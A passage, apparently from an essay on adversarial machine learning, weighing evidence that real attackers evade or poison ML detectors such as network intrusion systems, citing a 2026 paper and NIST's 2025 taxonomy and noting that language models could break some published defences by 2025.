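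That attacker needs some feedback from the detector, which is not always available. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally cannot query a network intrusion detector or see its parameters, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. According to the paper, simple changes made blindly are the most practical attack. It also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

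There is little evidence that real attackers have moved on to computed attacks. The dated cases of evasion and poisoning in NIST's 2025 taxonomy run from 2016 to 2022, and the offenders in them used wigs, blurred logos and large volumes of email. This supports the critics on what a defender should test first. It is weaker evidence of what attackers will do next, because the phishing competition suggests that a sophisticated attack takes a lot of skill and time, and software can now supply some of both. By 2025, language models could break some published defences without human help.
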